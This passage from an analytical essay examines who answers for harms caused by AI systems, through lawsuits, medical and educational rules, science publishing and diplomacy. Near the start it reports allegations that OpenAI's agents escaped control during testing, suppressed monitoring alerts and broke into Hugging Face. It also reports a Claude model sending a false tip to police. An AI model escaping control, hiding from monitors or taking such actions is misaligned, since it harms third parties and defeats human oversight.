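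- It deliberately removed safeguards from its models during experiments.
- In the weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
- By its own account, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

In Bonta's view, OpenAI did not need to foresee this particular attack, only that escaped agents would do something like it. The reply to Matthias's example of the lift uses the same reasoning. Under California's AB 316, OpenAI can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable, so the case may well depend on how specifically a company must foresee a harm.

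Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," and said that the people who create and operate the machines must accept responsibility (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He is suing two organisations, however, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and the complaint leaves room for 100 defendants he has not yet named.

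#### The two legal theories

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as clean air or safe roads. The theory suits a state because it lets Bonta ask a judge to remove a continuing danger without showing that every Californian at risk has already suffered a loss.

The theory's reach is uncertain. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld it against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in a 2021 opioid case because it thought nuisance law should not cover the marketing of lawful products. OpenAI's experiments were not products on sale, which may help Bonta, but he still has to persuade a court that the risk of being hacked by an escaped agent interferes with a right the public holds in common.

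The second theory is unfair competition, which in California covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models under strict control. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if each of 80 escapes counts, and $2.5 billion if each of a million misled users does. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it works. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to be compensated.

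According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says OpenAI refused to describe all the cases, and he alleges that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Without a description of each case, the number is hard to interpret, because it could include an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as one that attacked a company.

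#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". He told Boone that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

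The point about other laboratories could help or hurt OpenAI. A defendant that took the same precautions as the rest of its industry has some evidence that it took reasonable care, though courts can find a whole industry careless. But if every laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

As evidence against OpenAI, Bonta cites the company's own report that agents inside it had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This is a legitimate use of evidence, but it gives other developers a reason to publish less. A legal duty to report such incidents would weaken that reason, because a company could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet.

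No court has ruled on any of this. The parties do not dispute that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they disagree about whether OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and whether the company misled the public.

### A federal inquiry and a false tip

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the commission asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and force changes to its models. The commission has not accused either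 company of breaking the law.

The commission is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. Deception requires a misleading statement or omission, so a developer that has promised careful testing is easier to pursue than one that has promised nothing. Unfairness doesn't depend on promises, but many incidents would not qualify, because the commission must show that a practice caused or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

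In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic disclosed this type of behaviour in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers unintended actions Claude took on real websites. The police system had marked the tip as spam. The police still called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

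Anthropic was clearly accountable, because it had built the model and was running it. Reporting was harder, because the police could not tell that the tip came from an AI system and depended on Anthropic to notice and tell them. If a person had sent the tip, prosecutors could have asked whether he knew it was false. Here no employee knew, and nobody suffered a loss that would support a claim for damages. Anthropic had to explain itself to the police and the press, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, but no court was involved.

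### Cases that never reach a judgment

Lawsuits give a distorted picture of the harm AI systems do. People sue when they know that a system harmed them, can afford to sue, and expect to recover more than they spend. Moffatt met all three conditions because he had a screenshot and the tribunal charged C$125 in fees. A job applicant whom a program ranks 400th hears nothing, like the other rejected applicants, and may never learn that the program harmed them.

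Many of the remaining cases end in settlement. Insurance Journal notes that before the Key Largo verdict, suits over Tesla's driver-assistance systems had ended in settlement or dismissal without a trial. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement in the Key Largo case, according to Electrek (2026). If it had accepted, the plaintiffs would have been paid without any public finding about who was at fault. Companies are also more likely to settle claims they expect to lose, so a record of defendants winning at trial would be poor evidence that their systems are safe.

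The cases that do continue take years:

| Case | Harm began | Suit filed | Decision on who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | 2022 | 2023 | February 2024, against the airline |
| Tesla | 2019 | 2021 | August 2025, one third to Tesla; appeal pending in August 2026 |
| UnitedHealth | 2022 | 2023 | None in the February 2025 ruling, which let two claims proceed |
| Workday | Before 2023 | 2023 | None |
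| Florida against OpenAI | Before June 2026 | June 2026 | None; allegations |
| California against OpenAI | July 2026 | November 2026 | None; allegations |

The smallest claim was resolved first. Judge Lin will hear Workday's motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. Those motions concern only whether applicants may sue together. Employers may have replaced the disputed software with AI systems that interview candidates before a higher court decides when a software supplier is an employer's agent.

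## Rules in medicine, education, science and diplomacy

Courts decide who was responsible for a particular harm, usually years after it happened. Professions and governments also try to settle responsibility in advance by declaring what a person must answer for when AI does part of the work. These declarations show what the bodies issuing them have committed to, but not how they behave. Although many of these bodies cannot punish anyone, their declarations give licensing boards, employers and courts a standard for judging conduct.

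### Medicine

In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 81% of US doctors said they used AI at work, about twice the 2023 share, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing patients from written cases, but they argue in an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that doctors must still answer for treatment. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their reasons. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and no answer is correct for everyone. Many patients also differ from the people in clinical trials, so a good doctor often departs from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

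Suppose an 84-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat and often falls. A blood thinner would make a stroke less likely and a dangerous bleed more likely. An AI system may estimate both risks better than her doctor, but the choice also depends on whether she fears a stroke more than a bleed.

This example supports a role for the patient more clearly than one for the doctor, since the patient could in principle weigh the estimates herself. Parsons and Rodman also argue that someone who must answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That is probably true, but the difference isn't always an improvement. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow the AI system even when she thinks it is wrong.

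Parsons and Rodman argue that a doctor owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome, a condition that many professional codes lack. By that test, the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal did not own their decisions, although they signed them.

#### What the medical associations ask for

The AMA takes a similar position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework it published in August. It expects many of doctors' tasks to change but wants doctors to remain responsible for clinical judgement, which includes balancing competing risks and stepping in when technology fails a patient. Under another AMA policy, described in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, an AI system cannot hold a doctor's licence.

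The AMA represents doctors, who have an interest in keeping this work, and it also wants them to carry less of the legal risk. In comments on the White House's AI plan, it supported limits on doctors' liability for errors made by AI. In October 2026 it published a brief that assigns separate duties to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. In the brief, the AMA argues that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and use is outside their control, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such a clause makes one party cover the other's losses, so a hospital that signs one may have to pay for a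 developer's mistake.

Asking for both the final say and limited liability is consistent if each party answers for what it controls, even though it looks self-serving. If a model misreads scans from one brand of scanner, the developer should have tested for that, and a radiologist who reads a few of those scans a week could hardly have discovered it. She should still answer for ignoring a tumour she could see.

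In October 2025, the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted a statement that is hard to make consistent. WMA (2025) defines a "physician-in-the-loop" principle, under which a licensed doctor must review every AI output before it affects care, yet its preamble allows AI to perform some well-defined tasks independently. These provisions conflict unless "review" includes checking a sample of outputs afterwards. The statement also places final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment "always" with the doctor, while asking for legal liability to be shared in proportion to each party's role. These two demands are compatible, because a doctor can owe the patient an explanation for a decision even if the developer owes the compensation.

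Neither association can take away a doctor's licence. Licensing boards can, but their power generally covers only the people they license, so a board can discipline a doctor for relying on a bad model but can do nothing about the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical devices but not the practice of medicine. DiMe, a digital medicine society, notes that this puts the oversight of AI tools and the accountability of the doctors who use them under different frameworks. It also reports broad agreement that doctors should oversee care, but not on what that oversight involves.

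#### Failures that no single doctor could correct

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, examines four documented failures. The systems are old, but the failures show how little a rule about the treating doctor may cover:

- **IBM's Watson for Oncology** recommended cancer treatments. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that doctors at one New York hospital had trained the system on invented patients instead of real ones.
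- **Epic's sepsis model** warned hospitals about a life-threatening reaction to infection. University of Michigan researchers found in 2021 that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.
- **Google's eye-screening system** looked for damage from diabetes. In 11 Thai clinics it rejected 21% of the images nurses took, often because the rooms were poorly lit, as Google's own researchers reported in 2020.
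- **A risk score used by American hospitals** chose patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, those patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Researchers estimated in 2019 that correcting this would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 18% to 47%.

A cancer specialist could reject a bad recommendation from Watson. But a doctor treating one patient could not see that a risk score was unfair across thousands of patients, and a Thai nurse had not chosen a system that needed a darkened room. The people to question were the engineers who chose cost as the score's target and the managers who bought systems without testing them locally. Agyei calls the problem an "accountability vacuum", meaning that nobody has clearly assigned the work of testing, monitoring and correcting a system, or that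 nobody does it. She proposes assigning these duties for each stage of a system's life and creating a way to investigate incidents and compensate patients.

*Who's really in the loop?*, an essay in *The Lancet*, argues that relying on a human in the loop fails partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning an algorithm. A single reviewer also tends to miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. The essay proposes community bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems. That authority is the valuable part of the proposal, since a doctor can usually overrule an output but not switch off the system for later patients.

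#### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The chatbot, from a company called Doctronic, asks patients about their medicine and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). Utah waived its licensing rules under a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme for testing promising AI. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

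The case for the trial is that a doctor's signature on a routine renewal adds delay without adding safety. Suppose patients request 10,000 renewals, 20 of which would be dangerous. A doctor who skims the list catches 4 of the 20, but the wait for her approval leaves 200 patients without their tablets for two days. Catching those 4 is worth the delay for a cholesterol drug, because a two-day gap hardly matters, but gaps in a blood thinner could cause strokes. The argument is therefore stronger for drugs like blood thinners, and it also depends on how carefully doctors now read renewal requests. A renewal may also be the only time in a year that anyone asks whether the patient still needs the drug.

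Politico reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before Doctronic's chatbot worked alone, and that the company had malpractice insurance covering the AI. If reviewers found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The review would therefore reveal a bad system, but it could not show that the chatbot is safe enough for millions of renewals.

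Utah's medical licensing board, which had not known about the launch in advance, called on the state in April to halt the trial because of safety risks. The state refused. The board normally holds prescribers to account by threatening their licences, but Doctronic's chatbot has no licence. An injured patient could still sue the company, and the state could withdraw its waiver. But the officials who would have to withdraw it also approved the trial, so stopping it would mean admitting a mistake.

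### Education

#### Marking exams

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, said in 2024 that an AI system may not be the only marker of a student's work in the exams it regulates. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main British exam boards, applies a similar rule to coursework that teachers mark. A teacher may use an AI tool, but has to read all of the work, decide the mark and take responsibility for it. The reasons are fairness, the risk of bias, and public confidence, which the 2020 grading failure had damaged. Ofqual can fine an exam board that breaks its rule up to 10% of the board's turnover.

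Texas, by contrast, has used software to score most written answers in its school tests since the 2023–24 school year, and people have rescored about a quarter of them. When the Dallas school district asked for people to rescore thousands of reading tests, roughly two in five received a higher score, the district said. It had chosen tests it thought were marked too low, so the software's error rate across all tests was probably much lower. A family cannot contest its child's score as easily as the district, which could afford to contest thousands.

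Human markers are a weak safeguard if the aim is accuracy. In 2018 Ofqual compared the grades students received with those they would have got if a senior examiner had marked every answer. The two matched about 96% of the time in mathematics but only about 52% of the time in A-level English language and literature. An AI marker could plausibly do better than that. The better reason to require a human marker is that a student who appeals can ask the marker to justify the mark, though this is worth little if the marker reads fifty essays an hour and remembers none of them. An exam board could instead let AI mark first and have an examiner re-mark every contested script without seeing the AI's mark.

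#### Students accused by detectors

Teachers also use AI-based detection software to estimate the probability that a language model wrote a student's text. Unlike a plagiarism checker, the software cannot show a matching source, so neither the teacher nor the student can verify the result.

In October 2025 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university disputed the total but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared while applying for jobs with an incomplete transcript. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

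Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, sued after the university concluded that he had used AI for a history essay. A judge ruled in his favour in early 2026 and ordered the university to clear his record, but most students can't afford to sue over an essay.

Like the benefits office's fraud model, even a good detector produces many false flags when few people cheat. Suppose a university runs 75,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 1% of honest work:

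| Share of essays written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 675 | About 1 in 10 |
| 2% | 1,200 | 735 | Nearly 4 in 10 |

A detector's flag is therefore a reason to talk to the student but not to punish her. The Joint Council likewise tells schools to consider a detector's result together with other evidence, such as earlier work. But both the result and the other evidence may make a student look suspicious if she writes differently from her classmates. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Detectors have changed since then, and a university should test its detector on its own students' work before relying on it.

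Teachers reply that without detectors, students who cheat gain an advantage over those who don't. This is a fair concern, and the alternatives take time. Talking to 200 students about their essays for ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. The current arrangement saves that time by making accused students prove their innocence with drafts and browsing history, while the company that sold the detector explains nothing to them.

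### Science

#### Why an AI system cannot be an author

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, a few papers listed it as an author. *Nature* and *Science* banned this in January 2023, and the main bodies that advise journals followed. Under the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. A current AI system can do the first two but cannot be accountable, because nobody can summon it to an inquiry and it has no career to lose. The Committee on Publication Ethics adds that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.

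Journals can reject or retract a paper and inform the authors' employer. These penalties matter to a scientist, which is why the rule requires people.

Rules that bar AI systems from being listed as authors can let a researcher take credit for work she did not do and may not understand. Agents4Science, an online conference organised from Stanford in October 2025, instead required an AI system to be the first author of each paper, but still held the human co-authors responsible for the content. Some medical journals already separate credit from responsibility by asking one author to act as guarantor for the whole paper. A paper could similarly describe exactly what the AI system did and name the person who vouches for the result.

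#### Invented references

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that don't exist. An invented reference is useful evidence for an editor because it takes minutes to check and shows that the authors never read what they cited.

In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells detection software, reported more than 100 invented references in about 50 of the roughly 4,800 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Each paper had passed peer review. The organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. This is true, but readers have less reason to trust that authors checked their tables if they didn't check their references. The 2026 rules of ICLR, another large AI conference, require authors to disclose their use of language models, hold authors responsible for whatever the models contribute, and allow the organisers to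 reject papers that don't comply.

arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, acted in two steps. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to produce. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs that section, announced a penalty for authors whose papers contain clear proof that they didn't check a language model's output, such as invented references. They lose the right to post for a year, and afterwards may post only papers that a reputable journal or conference has accepted.

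arXiv holds every author fully responsible for the whole paper. The rule avoids the problem of many hands, but it can punish a statistician who checked her own part carefully and trusted a colleague with the references. The penalty may also lose its value as a test of care. Software can now confirm that each reference exists, so a careless author can remove the evidence of carelessness without reading anything. Editors would then have to look for mistakes that are harder to find, such as a real paper cited for something it doesn't say.

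#### Proofs that a computer has checked

AI systems now write mathematical proofs that no person has read line by line. Many are in a form that can be verified by a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Mathematicians therefore do not need to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. A proof checker is better than a human referee at the narrow task of checking whether the steps are valid.

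A person still has to vouch that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Lean checks the formal version, and a mistake in writing it can turn a hard problem into an easy one. For example, Lean will confirm that 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because it defines subtraction for them to stop at zero. Someone who forgot this could announce a correct proof of a different theorem from the one they intended.

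A similar mix-up occurred in late 2025. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős as it was worded on a website that collects his problems. Its proof, written in Lean, was correct, but it did not settle the harder version that Erdős and three colleagues had published in 1996.

Someone also has to vouch that a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, explained that the model had found existing papers that he hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post. Proof checkers test whether a proof is valid, so they could not have caught the announcement's false claim that the problems had been unsolved.

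A mathematician who signs an AI-written formal proof is responsible for less than she would be with a traditional proof, but she can meet that responsibility more reliably. She needs to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, which may fill two pages even when the proof fills thousands. Experimental work has no equivalent, because a program can check whether a calculation follows from the data but not whether researchers collected the data honestly.

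### Diplomacy

#### Human control of weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment was modest, since neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, but it gave diplomats agreed wording to build on.

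The Lima commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. In 1983 Soviet early-warning computers reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. If he had passed the warning on as genuine and Soviet leaders had launched missiles in response, people would still have made every decision. An AI system that interprets satellite data could mislead a president in the same way without breaking the commitment.

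Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. The accounts that followed overlap only partly:

| Source | What it reports | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts |
| Trump, 2026 | Agreement that some "joint guardrails" are needed | Remarks without details |
| China, 2026 | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's account |
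| Scott Bessent, US treasury secretary, 2026 | Agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Remarks |

The Trump and Chinese versions come from Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports Bessent's version and notes that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement he described. Bessent's version would be the broadest of the American commitments, since it covers all military decisions made with AI, not only nuclear ones. It is also the easiest to deny, because nobody can show that China agreed to it.

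His version is weaker than the Lima text in one respect, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Some loose reading of "involved" may be unavoidable. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, since a sailor would be too slow to approve each shot. If the agreement permits these guns, it must count the officer who switched them to automatic as involved. By the same reasoning, an officer who launches a thousand drones in the morning would count as involved in whatever they attack that afternoon.

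No court or inspector enforces any of these statements. A state that broke one would face protests and perhaps retaliation, but only if the other side found out, and neither government will let a rival examine its command software. After an earlier summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In Bovens's terms, the dialogue could become a place where each side asks the other for explanations, but the only consequences would be those the two governments chose to impose.

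Elke Schwarz objects to the way governments use the word "responsible". In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, which implies answering to particular people. She argues that the word can be influential as a political slogan without anyone explaining it. She also thinks the debate about responsible military AI concentrates too much on legal compliance, because an attack can be lawful and still wrong. The US–China statements fit her criticism, since they mention human control but nobody to whom the humans would answer. Civilians would be the people most affected by a mistaken attack, but they have no part in the dialogue.

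#### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would handle public procurement. He said government contracts would become completely free of corruption. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's online services website, where it helped people obtain documents. The National Agency for Information Society, a state body, had developed it with Microsoft.

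Although Diella has the title of minister, the presidential decree made Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. If Diella recommends the wrong company for a road contract, parliament can question Rama and vote him out, and he can't blame Diella. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

Suppose the system gave a losing company's bid for the road contract too few points for experience. The company can complain to Albania's Public Procurement Commission, but the commission will need to know which criteria the system applied and who set them. An official at the ministry that wanted the road should therefore sign the award and be able to provide that information. Rama is too far from the decision to explain the score, and Diella could produce an explanation without being accountable for it.

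Rama reasonably defends having an AI minister on the grounds that human officials have taken bribes and software has no use for money. But the people who write the criteria, choose the data and maintain the system can be bribed. In December 2025 a court placed the head and deputy head of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The accusations concerned the agency's own contracts, not Diella's recommendations.
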